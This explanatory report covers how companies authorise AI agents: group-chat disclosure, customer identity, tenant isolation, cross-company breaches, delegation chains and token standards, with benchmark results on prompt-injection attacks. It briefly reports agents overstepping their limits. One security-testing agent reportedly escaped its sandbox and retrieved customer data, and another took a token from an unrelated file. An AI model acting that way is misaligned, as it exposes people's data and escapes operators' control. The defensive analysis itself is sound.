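The service checked the boundary around the tenant, but protection inside it depended on whether an agent searched for a record or fetched it directly. If the retailer were the tenant and its departments were the fleets, a sales agent with the identifier of a payroll note could have read the note. The researchers expect the outer boundary to hold, but they worked within a single tenant and did not test it. They also built the service themselves, so the faults they reported are more convincing than the clean results. A company that uses shared memory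 should test both search and direct fetching with the same keys its agents use.

### A salary question in front of twelve people

Suppose Elif manages the finance team, and only she and two colleagues may read everyone's pay. In a channel that all twelve team members can read, she asks the agent what each member earns. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a similar case with a chief financial officer, and notes that there is no standard way to limit an agent to the permissions that everyone in a channel shares.

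Muses-Bench scores the reply to each user separately, so it doesn't test this situation. Its right response is to give an authorised manager the figures. SudoBench doesn't test it either, because it checks whether the requester may have something done, not who will read the result.

If the agent checks only Elif's rights, it posts twelve salaries to twelve readers, or 144 combinations of reader and salary. The three people with payroll access may see all twelve salaries and the other nine may see only their own, so 45 combinations are permitted. The other 99 are improper disclosures, all resulting from one correctly authorised request.

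*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of grid to explain why serving a group is harder than serving one person. Its tests suggest that models handle groups poorly. In simulated workplace conversations, GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 26.7% of group chats and 14.2% of equivalent one-to-one chats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 23.5% and 9.9%. The group-chat prompts had specified which participants should not receive the information. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that software should enforce such limits by fixed rules.

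One such rule lets the agent use a document only if everyone who will see the answer may read it. If V is the set of those people and R(d) is the set who may read document d, the rule requires V ⊆ R(d). When an answer draws on several documents, each reader needs access to all of them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text that combines them. The rule already covers the person asking, who is one of the readers, and it also works for scheduled posts, which have readers but no requester.

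The check is safest before the model sees the data, because a model cannot paraphrase data it never received. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies a similar rule to an agent's memory. The system records who was present when the agent learned a fact, and includes that fact in a later prompt only if everyone now present was there. If it can't tell who is present, it uses only public information. No forbidden fact entered the prompt in any of 79 synthetic scenarios, although Liu acknowledges that this follows from the rule itself.

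If the agent checks every reader's access, Elif can't get salary figures in the channel, even though she is entitled to them. Unless the company has explicitly released the team's total pay, the agent may also have to withhold that, because the total comes from the same restricted records. Under Liu's version, if the agent learns something in a chat with Elif and Marco and hears it again in a chat with Elif and Ruth, the agent still can't mention it when all three are together.

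The agent can use fewer documents as the channel grows. If each of Elif's eleven colleagues could read 90% of the documents she asks about, and their access were independent, only 0.9¹¹, or 31%, of the documents would be open to all eleven. Colleagues' rights usually overlap, so the real share would probably be higher, but one person with very limited access can still block most answers. If Ruth can read only orders, the agent can use no other restricted data while she is in the channel, just as if the channel's agent account had only her rights.

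The agent could instead answer Elif privately, which reduces V to one person. Microsoft uses another compromise for Copilot in Teams group chats, a feature in public preview. Copilot draws on the data of whoever asks and posts the answer immediately if everyone in the chat can open the sources. Otherwise, it first shows the answer privately to the asker, who can approve or reject it.

| Rule | What Elif receives | What her colleagues see | Main cost |
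|---|---|---|---|
| Check the asker | All 12 salaries | All 12 salaries | 99 improper disclosures |
| Check every reader | A refusal | A refusal | An authorised manager gets no answer |
| Reply privately if any reader lacks access | All 12 salaries | No salaries | The team has no shared record of the answer |
| Ask the asker to approve | A preview of all 12 salaries | All 12 salaries if she approves | Safety depends on Elif's judgement |

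Microsoft's approach suits information that the asker is free to share, such as a draft plan. It suits salaries less well, because Elif's right to read her colleagues' pay doesn't give her the right to publish it. If she approves without thinking, all 99 improper disclosures still occur. For payroll, the retailer would do better to check every reader's access rights before posting and offer Elif a private reply when the check fails. The agent must then mark the salaries as restricted in its memory, or they could reappear in the channel when Marco asks about the budget.

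Even a correct check covers only the people who are in the channel when the agent posts. If the channel lets new members read old messages, someone who joins in January can read an answer the agent gave in November. The retailer therefore needs to check a newcomer's rights against the messages already in the channel, or keep restricted answers out of any channel that may gain members.

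## Agents that serve customers and work across companies

When someone new joins the finance channel, the retailer can look up that person's rights in its own systems, but it has no such record for a stranger who asks for a refund in its website's chat window. The retailer has to establish which customer this is, then let the agent use that customer's records without exposing those of the other 49,999. If the agent makes a mistake, the retailer has to answer for it to someone outside the company.

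### Verifying an outsider

An employer creates its employees' accounts and knows whom they belong to. Customers usually create their own, but the retailer rarely needs to know the legal identity of a customer called Ines, only that the person asking for the money placed order 7141. A login is fairly good evidence of this, but her name, address and order number are poor evidence because anyone who has seen the parcel may know all three.

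ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle IT requests and other internal services, had a flaw of this kind. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, someone could impersonate another user without logging in and do whatever that user was allowed to do. AppOmni, the security company that reported the flaw, said an attacker needed only an employee's email address (Knowles, 2026, *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*). The attacker could then have AI agents act under the employee's name.

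ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It repaired the systems it hosts in October 2025 and provided updates to customers who run their own, but eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation* reports that the company did not notify customers more widely until January 2026. ServiceNow said it had not observed any exploitation, and MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* includes the same finding from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The cause was an ordinary software fault in how the platform identified users, so a model that followed its instructions perfectly would still have served an impostor.

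Customer-service chatbots have had similar weaknesses. The security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for reporting them, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* Some chatbots that email transcripts to customers did not properly check who was asking, so a company could end up sending a fraudulent message to a stranger from its trusted address, a risk few people would associate with emailing a transcript.

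The retailer can match the identity check to the action. Anyone may ask about opening hours, but only a logged-in customer may see an order. Changing an email address needs further confirmation, which should go to the old address because an impostor could supply the new one.

### When the customer sends an agent

Ines may also have her own agent, which visits the retailer's website for her. The retailer chose the model, instructions and permissions for its own agent, but has no such control over Ines's agent and may not know that hers exists.

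In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that major US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In many cases, customers had given the agent their username and password, against the bank's terms of service. An agent that logs in this way impersonates the customer, and Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST warn that companies may struggle to tell the agent from the person.

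With Ines's password, her agent can change her delivery address and spend on her saved card. If she later denies ordering a sofa, the retailer's log shows her login but not who chose the sofa. Limits designed for people may also fail. Ines might dispute two orders in an evening, while an agent could dispute all 60 of her past orders in a few minutes.

The retailer could try to block anything that looks automated, but customers who find their agents useful would have a reason to disguise them better. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that the secure route must also be the easy one, or customers will go on sharing passwords. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is working on agent credentials tied to users' identities, but this work is at an early stage.

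Card payments are further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). A cardholder authorises an agent to make purchases, and the shop and the banks on both sides can see that an agent made them. This delegation lets the shop treat an agent differently from its user, but the shop still relies on the agent to have understood what Ines wanted.

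### Keeping customers' records apart

Tenant isolation means keeping each organisation's data separate when several organisations share a service. Suppose a software firm supplies the refund agent to 200 shops, and the retailer is shop number 12. Each shop is a tenant, and each shop's customers should be able to access only their own orders. The same technique can enforce the boundaries between shops and between customers.

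Ines, customer 18204, writes that the lamp from order 7141 arrived broken. In a careless design, the model chooses the customer as well as the order:

1. Ines logs in, and the website opens a session that records her shop and customer number.
2. The harness passes her message to the model.
3. The model writes a refund request containing a shop, a customer number, an order number and an amount.
4. The harness sends the request with the agent's service account, which can refund any customer of any shop.
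5. The payment system confirms that this account may issue refunds, and pays.

The login no longer matters after the second step. The model may take the customer number from Ines's message, an earlier search or its own guess. If it writes 18240 instead of 18204, every later check still succeeds, because the service account is allowed to refund either customer. Instructing the model to use only the logged-in customer's number would not make those checks catch a wrong one.

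In a safer design, the model supplies only the order number and the amount. The harness takes the shop and customer from the session, which the website stores on its own server, where neither Ines nor the model can edit it. The search for the order then looks like this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM orders
WHERE shop_id     = :shop_from_session
  AND customer_id = :customer_from_session
  AND order_id    = :order_from_model;
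```

If the model writes 7114 by mistake, the search finds nothing unless Ines also placed that order. The search needs the shop condition because two shops can have the same customer and order numbers. If Ines has placed six orders, a mistake by the model can now reach only those six instead of every order in 200 shops. The safer design would prevent all of the website agent's estimated three identity errors a day if they were all wrong customer numbers.

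This protection depends on the harness's code. A programmer might add a second tool for searching past orders and forget to limit it to the current customer's orders. The firm can guard against this by giving the harness a separate token for each session, valid for only one customer, and having the order database and the payment system enforce that limit.

| Design | The model picks another customer | A tool lacks the customer condition | A stranger logs in as Ines |
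|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the customer | Wrong customer's order refunded | Other customers' orders exposed | Stranger can request refunds |
| Session fixes the customer | Not possible | Other customers' orders exposed | Stranger can request refunds |
| Session fixes the customer, and the receiving systems enforce it | Not possible | Request fails | Stranger can request refunds |

The last column is the same in every row because isolation depends on the login being correct. The model could also refund the wrong one of Ines's own orders under any of the designs.

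The text the model reads needs the same separation as the database. If the agent keeps one memory for all conversations, it could repeat Ines's address to the next customer without searching for anything. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate working context for each outside party. They also describe a way to keep personal details from the model. For example, the model writes a placeholder for a date of birth, and other software inserts the real date only if the recipient is authorised to receive it.

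### Data that crossed between companies

Asana, which makes project-management software, released a connector on 1 May 2025 that let customers use their Asana data in AI applications. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to other software. The security company UpGuard (2025) reports that a bug in the connector could have shown one organisation's data to users at another. Asana found the bug on 4 June.

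Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The data at risk included tasks, comments and uploaded files. UpGuard reports no sign that anyone viewed another organisation's data. Asana attributed the exposure to its own code and ruled out an attack. Its incident report did not explain the coding error, according to Jessica Lyons in The Register, so outsiders can't tell which check failed.

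Asana took the connector offline until 17 June, corrected the code and made customers reconnect manually. It also asked them to delete any data they had received that belonged to someone else, because correcting the code could not remove those copies. Asana's current documentation describes a second version of the connector and a way for a company's administrators to block individual AI applications from using it.

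The theft of tokens from Salesloft, a sales-software company, affected many of its customers. Companies use Salesloft's AI chat agent, Drift, in sales, and many had connected it to their Salesforce customer databases. Salesloft held the tokens for those connections. MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens.

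*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that thieves used the stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The theft involved no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, which accepted the tokens because they were valid, and the chat agent's behaviour played no part.

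Even perfect tenant isolation inside Drift would not have prevented the theft, because the thieves had valid tokens for the individual tenants. Narrower token scopes could have limited it. For instance, a token that could only add sales contacts could not have exported support cases.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, which ended the thieves' access through them. But the thieves had searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems, so companies had to replace those too. On 28 August, Google extended its warning to every service connected to Drift after finding that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

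An agent's own behaviour does appear to have caused a more recent breach at the software company WorkOS. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher's security-testing agent escaped its isolated environment and retrieved customer records.

### What the company must answer for

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Moffatt booked at the ordinary price, then learned from employees that Air Canada did not allow applications after travel, and claimed 880 Canadian dollars.

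British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It rejected Air Canada's argument, one of several, that the chatbot was a separate legal person (barnoldlaw, 2024). It held that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024). McMillan's *A Word of Caution* explains that this sum was the difference between the two fares, and that it did not matter whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

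The ruling is a small-claims decision, so other courts do not have to follow it. In a message to colleagues, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it low-level and thought the analysis rather superficial (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). McMillan adds that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so a company would be unwise to expect a better result because its chatbot runs on a language model.

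The case also shows that a company can be liable for something it never authorised. Air Canada's policy did not allow late applications, but the airline still had to pay. Suppose the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but its agent tells Ines that she has 60. She returns the lamp on day 45, and the payment system refuses the refund. The access controls have worked, but on the tribunal's reasoning the retailer may still owe Ines the money.

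Conversely, the retailer authorises its agent to make small goodwill payments that no customer could demand. Authorisation determines what the agent can do in the company's systems, while liability depends on the law and on what the customer reasonably relied on.

For this reason, the retailer's daily cap on overpayments doesn't limit the cost of false promises. If the agent gave the wrong deadline to 3,000 customers in a day, and a tenth of them relied on it for a 60-euro item, the retailer could owe 18,000 euros before the payment system recorded anything unusual. A better safeguard is to have the agent answer such questions only from approved text and decline when there is none. Reid and colleagues found that some companies already run their customer-facing agents this way.

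*Moffatt* concerned a statement, so it gives less guidance on agents that act, and less still when the agent belongs to the customer. *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* (Tiarsmith, August 2026) described an agent that, to get its user a place in a gym class, took a shortcut he had not approved. Lawyers in several countries disagreed about who had committed a crime.

### Why controls weaken between companies

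Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote their framework for the Australian government. They sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The agents all come from that organisation | The finance agent passes a payment to the payments agent |
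| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a shared set of rules | The shared arrangement vouches for its members | A purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers' agents in a marketplace |
| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole; shared standards are voluntary | Each side verifies the other or withholds trust | An unknown customer's agent asks for a refund |

Once Ines sends an agent of her own, the retailer no longer governs every agent in the conversation. Reid and colleagues warn against placing the website agent in the top tier just because the retailer owns the only agent it knows about. The conversation belongs in the federated tier if Ines has logged in, accepted the retailer's terms and can be relied on to follow them. Otherwise it belongs in the open tier.

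The retailer often can't tell which tier a conversation is in, because an agent with Ines's password looks like Ines, so it is prudent to design for the open tier. For customer service, Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the agent to a narrow task and a few tools, none of which can do serious harm, and testing it against people who try to misuse it. These limits make the agent less flexible, and some customers will need a human employee instead.

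A company that controls both agents in an exchange can read both sets of records, test the agents together, withdraw either agent's access and reverse a faulty entry. When another company runs the second agent, the first company can still withdraw its own agent's access, but it needs the other company's cooperation for the other steps. The two companies may misunderstand each other even if they use a shared form, since they can attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised".

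Reid and colleagues illustrate the loss of control with a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that the limit should have been $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit in its own system, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. An administrator could cancel the order within one company, but here the supplier may already have set stock aside or shipped it, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

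The buyer could have prevented this by making the agent check its limit again just before committing. A shared marketplace can add protections that neither company could impose alone. For example, it can require both agents to confirm the terms in a fixed format and delay the deal long enough for someone to cancel it, though the delay loses some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

The supplier has the opposite problem, because it cannot see the buyer's new limit. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) argue in *Provable Authority* that a company receiving an instruction can usually check that the signature is genuine but not that the authority behind it is still current. They work for ChainIT, which sells, as a remedy, a credential that permits one exact transaction and expires after use. The gap is real and older than AI agents, since a finance director can also sign an order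 after the company has reduced the director's authority.

In the open tier, a company may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. If the retailer offered a welcome voucher to every new customer, one person with 88 agents might collect 88 vouchers. Credentials tying each agent to a verified person would prevent this, but no widely trusted body issues them yet, and nobody can require every agent to carry one.

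The framework shows where controls stop better than it shows how often failures occur. It draws on published research and consultations with some companies, and much of its evidence about the open tier comes from simulations and hypothetical cases. As of mid-2026, those companies rarely connected agents to one another by design. In the Asana and Drift incidents, a faulty connector and stolen tokens spread the damage from one company to hundreds of others without any agents negotiating with each other.

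## Limiting access along a chain of delegation

Narrower tokens would have limited the Drift theft even if nobody had predicted how the thieves would get in. Such tokens follow the principle of least privilege, which is that a person or program should have only the rights its current task requires, and only while the task lasts. An agent that passes part of a task to another agent must also pass on some authority. Least privilege then requires attenuation, the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from one agent to the next.

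### Narrowing authority at each hop

Each transfer of authority from one party to the next is a hop. At every hop, the receiver should get only what appears both in the sender's authority and in the new grant:

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Gᵢ

Sᵢ₋₁ is the access the sender holds, Gᵢ is the new grant, and Sᵢ is the access the receiver can use. If Sᵢ₋₁ and Gᵢ both limit an amount, the lower limit applies.

Suppose Elif asks a coordinating agent to clear 40 overdue refunds. The coordinator works out the amount of each refund and passes each payment to a refund agent.

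| | New grant | Resulting rights | Largest possible payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elif | None (these are her own rights) | Read all orders, refund any order up to €500, read payroll | €500 per order |
| Coordinating agent | Read and refund the 40 orders, up to €200 each; change delivery addresses | Read and refund the 40 orders, up to €200 each | €8,000 |
| Refund agent | Refund order 7141, up to €60 | Refund order 7141, up to €60 | €60 |

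The coordinator can't read payroll because its grant doesn't include payroll access. It can't change addresses either, because Elif didn't have that right to pass on. If the refund agent's model misreads the order number as 7114 or the amount as 600 euros, the payment system rejects the request.

This protection disappears if the refund agent has a broad account to fall back on. Suppose an earlier project left it with a service account that can refund any order up to 1,000 euros. The payment system rejects the faulty request, the harness automatically retries with the service account, and the retailer pays 600 euros to the wrong customer. Authority narrowed correctly at both hops, but the agent used authority that was never delegated through the chain. PocketOS's agent did something similar when it encountered a credential mismatch and took a token from an unrelated file.

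To prevent this, the retailer can give the refund agent an account that proves its identity but has no right to issue refunds. The payment system can also refuse any refund request without a delegated token. When a token fails, the harness should stop and report the failure instead of trying other credentials.

Software outside the agents also has to calculate the intersection. If the coordinator's model wrote the refund agent's permissions, a mistake or a stranger's instructions could make them too broad.

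*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, builds a fuller system on the same rule. A scope covers resources, types of action and classes of data, and each of these can only shrink at each hop. The scope also lists forbidden combinations of actions, and this list can only grow. Each chain has budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions, and whatever earlier agents have used counts against the agents that follow. If the coordinator may take 40 irreversible actions and has taken 35, a refund agent starts with five. Two refund agents working at the same time must draw on one shared count; otherwise each could take the same five.

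Muruaga proves that under these conditions no agent can reach more than the agent before it. In the proof, "blast radius" means the set of resources an agent can still reach, each with a company-assigned score from 0 to 1. It isn't an estimate of losses, and a database with too low a score will look safer than it is. The proof covers only requests that go through the gateway that enforces the scopes, so it doesn't apply to a refund agent that can bypass the gateway with a second account.

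### What the newer standards add

On-behalf-of tokens can record a whole chain of agents, but the server that issues them doesn't have to narrow the scopes at each delegation. NIST's August post mentions several standards, some still in draft, that could address parts of this problem.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) makes the token useless on its own. The agent's program keeps a private key and uses it to sign a short proof for every request, and the payment system rejects the token if the proof is missing or signed with another key. If Drift's tokens had worked this way, the thieves would also have needed the matching keys. DPoP doesn't prevent a mistaken refund, though, because the agent's program signs that request with the right key.

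SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program, or workload, its own identity. A service on the company's infrastructure checks facts about the program, such as where it is running, then issues a short-lived credential and keeps renewing it, so nobody has to store a password in a file. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is an emerging standard for using such identities when a request passes through several systems. A workload identity can prove that the refund agent sent a request, but not that Elif wanted it. If one program runs all of the finance team's agents, those agents may also share a single identity.

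An identity assertion grant helps an agent connect to another application on an employee's behalf. The company's login service issues a signed statement about Dana that only the other application will accept. The agent exchanges the statement for that application's access token, without sending Dana through another consent screen. This would spare the finance team many of its 48 logins and let an administrator decide centrally which connections to allow. But it works only if the application trusts the company's login service, and the resulting token can still have a broad scope.

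Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) make the permission itself more precise. An ordinary scope might be "refunds.create", while a rich request can specify the order and the amount:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "actions": ["create"],
    "order": "7141",
    "max_amount": { "currency": "EUR", "value": "60.00" }
  }]
}
```

The payment system has to interpret and enforce these fields, and they have to be filled in correctly. If the model misreads the order number before it requests the token, the token will authorize the wrong refund, however narrow the permission is.

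Transaction tokens carry signed details of the original request, such as who made it and what it was for, through a company's internal systems. The payment system can then read what Elif asked for without relying on the coordinator's summary. This would help when one agent hands another a payment request and drops the read-only restriction. But the details can't be more specific than the original request. Elif asked for "overdue refunds", so the token doesn't show whether order 7141 is overdue.

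Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let any holder add restrictions but not remove them. The coordinator could therefore restrict its token for the refund agent without contacting a central server. Neither format requires this, and if the coordinator passes its token on unchanged, the refund agent receives all of the coordinator's authority.

A company can also move access decisions out of individual applications and into a separate policy service. AuthZEN standardises how applications query that service, for example to check whether this agent may refund order 7141 for Elif now. The retailer can then change a rule in one place for every application, and the service can check that Elif still works there. The retailer still has to write the rules and make sure every application queries the service.

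Finally, a proxy can hold the credentials so that the model never sees them, as in Claude Tag. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes a stricter version for agents that write software, with the agent in an untrusted container, a broker in a second container and the privileged operations in a third. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* lists Aembit, a commercial product that keeps credentials for other systems out of agents. A proxy will still attach the credential to a mistaken request unless it also checks what the request would do.

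### Gaps between the standards

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines how well current tools and standards would contain an agent whose model an attacker fully controls. It covers four threats: an agent misusing authority it legitimately holds, a thief reusing a stolen token, an agent gaining permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent with overly broad rights.

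They first built a simple agent system with one broad credential and no check outside the model. All four attacks succeeded, which was inevitable given the design, so it was more useful to examine whether real tools are any better. The pair ran LangGraph with a scripted program in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP, the standard behind Asana's connector.

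The three toolkits provided none of the protections by default. None is presented as an authorisation system, so the finding is mainly a warning to developers who assume these protections are already in place. The finding is consistent with Mellafe Zuvic's audit of a partly overlapping group of toolkits. MCP does better because its tokens are short-lived and work with only one server, but it has no rule for narrowing authority when one agent delegates to another.

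Dantuluri and Sundi then compared nine standards with eight requirements.

| Requirement | Standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrowing at each hop | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Tokens that only one program can use | SPIFFE, DPoP, mutual TLS (a certificate-based alternative to DPoP) |
| Short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
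| Automatic replacement of keys | SPIFFE |
| Prompt withdrawal of authority throughout the chain | None |
| Complete audit records that reveal tampering | None |
| Decisions made outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

None of the nine standards covers the whole list, and even together they would only partly cover withdrawal and audit. The comparison didn't include RAR, transaction tokens or AuthZEN, and some ratings are debatable. For example, one of the paper's tables shows MCP partly covering key replacement and withdrawal of authority but not audit, while another shows the opposite.

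The most practical gap is in how the standards fit together. At each step of delegation, an agent should receive a token that grants less access than the last, works only for that agent and expires soon. Something outside the model should check the token. Existing standards can supply each of these properties, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them.

To show that a combination is possible, they wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python that issues such tokens and checks every call. They ran 2,000 random scenarios in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with the broad credential could take all 8,100 actions, while one with a token from the broker could take an average of 1.5. The ratio depends on the size of the simulated company. More importantly, the reach of the sub-agent with the broker's token depended on its task and would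 stay the same in a larger company.

The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens in a random test and withstood 11 deliberate attacks on its design. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, too little delay to justify leaving it out. A stolen token worked when the thief could also pass as the program it belonged to, so tokens are only as secure as the system that identifies programs.

Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocked all four threats, but it stops misuse of legitimate authority only when the attacker wants something outside the grant. For example, a refund agent with a valid token for order 7141 can still refund a lamp that arrived undamaged. They tested the broker without a live model, and they have not connected it to the toolkits or released its code. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

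### When every step is allowed

Narrow permissions can still be dangerous in combination. The finance agent might need payroll data for the monthly accounts and email for questions to suppliers. If it reads the payroll and then emails a supplier, it could send out everyone's salary without exceeding either permission. A system that checks each request separately can't detect this, because the email is dangerous only if the agent has already read the payroll.

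A history-dependent rule allows or blocks an action based on earlier ones. In Muruaga's system, the gateway records the types of action an agent has taken during a session. Before allowing another action, it checks whether that action would complete a forbidden combination. If "read payroll" and "send outside email" are a forbidden pair, the gateway blocks whichever comes second. The model can't erase the record because the gateway keeps it.

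Rules that forbid pairs of actions in the same session are easy to write but crude. They ignore order, so an agent that has emailed a supplier can't then read the payroll, even though the email can't have contained any salaries. A company can lift a restriction before a session starts if the task requires both actions, such as sending the payroll to an outside accountant.

Rules about pairs of actions can also miss a leak that takes three or more steps. The agent might read the payroll, copy it into a note and send the note to Ruth. The retailer can't sensibly forbid any two of these actions, since the agent often writes notes and messages colleagues. Muruaga therefore adds rules for longer sequences, and these rules do take order into account.

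He proves that no forbidden outcome can occur if the list covers at least one pair of actions necessary for each outcome, the gateway checks requests one at a time, and the list doesn't change during the session. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because somebody has to think of every forbidden outcome in advance.

Muruaga tested the system on three public collections of attacks on agents. In InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), he assumed that the model had already chosen the harmful action and checked only whether the gateway would block it. In AgentDojo, he ran a live agent and inserted the attacker's action after the agent's first legitimate one.

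| Test | Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| ASB | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 100% figures follow from the set-up, because nothing else could stop the action. The system did best against data theft, which typically needs two steps, and worst against direct harm, which may need only one. In 60.4% of the direct-harm cases, the attack was a single action of a type the agent was allowed to take, and only a check on the action's details could have caught it. The retailer would need such a check for refunds, for instance a token that specifies the order and amount.

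A single omission from the list can let many attacks succeed. When Muruaga removed one pair from the rules for InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Four exploited a missing pair, and in the other 14 the harmful action was the same type as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event.

With the protection, the agent also completed fewer tasks. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, with attacks present, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 84% without the system. With it, the agent completed about 76% when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and 70% when the system refused all of those actions. Even with the approvals, the agent completed about a tenth fewer tasks than it did without the system.

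It is less clear how much of the benefit came from looking at history. Muruaga also ran Progent, which applies hand-written policies to an agent's tool calls, on AgentDojo. Both systems stopped every attack and completed similar shares of the tasks, so careful rules for individual calls may do as well on this benchmark. The InjecAgent result is better evidence for history-dependent rules, since removing just one pair made such a difference.

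Muruaga wrote separate rules for each test environment, consisting of three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences. That is a manageable amount of work, but a company wouldn't know its attackers' aims as precisely as he knew the benchmarks.

He also tried 24 attacks designed with full knowledge of the system, and it blocked 23. The one that succeeded split its steps between two sessions, because the record of past actions is cleared at the start of each session. This is a serious weakness for a team's agent with lasting memory, which could save salaries in a note on Monday and email the note on Tuesday, when the gateway's record is empty. Labels that stay with the data, as in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, would still mark the note as restricted.

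### NIST's project

A company combining all these parts has no official design to copy. In a February 2026 concept paper, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed to develop one. Booth and colleagues planned to build an example from commercial products in the centre's laboratories, then publish a practice guide on how to reproduce it. They were considering MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, along with standards for managing accounts and writing access policies. They wanted to identify and authorise agents, link each agent to its user, log its actions and track where its data came from.

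The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In a 27 August post that draws on those responses, NIST argues that companies are repeating old mistakes in their hurry to use agents.

Besides shared passwords, the post criticises permanent keys, which developers often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key can keep working for years, even though the agent that uses it may exist for only a few minutes.

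Granting broad access is another old mistake, and it is riskier now because an agent may try many routes to its goal and find a forgotten credential. Agents that run under an employee's local account combine several of these problems and are hard to list in a central register. For agents that must run locally, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend a secure harness or a sandbox. They also warn against asking people to approve too much, because people then stop reading the requests.

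On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens, issued jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA, as Mascellino reports. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

The laboratory project has moved more slowly. In November, Galluzzo's listing still described it as planned. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" for "super intelligence" and offers a summary of the responses and an online resource hub. The centre has replaced its fixed comment period with a rolling one.

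### Are existing standards the right foundation?

Fisher and Galluzzo argue that today's identity standards are the foundation for the protocols agents will need, although they will have to evolve. Many identity specialists agree. The Better Identity Coalition told NIST that any discussion of agent security should start with identity (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) sees a gap between the detailed answers agents need from identity systems and what companies have put in place.

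There is good evidence that companies could do much more with existing access controls. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 public MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. A new architecture wouldn't help a company that leaves its server open in this way. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

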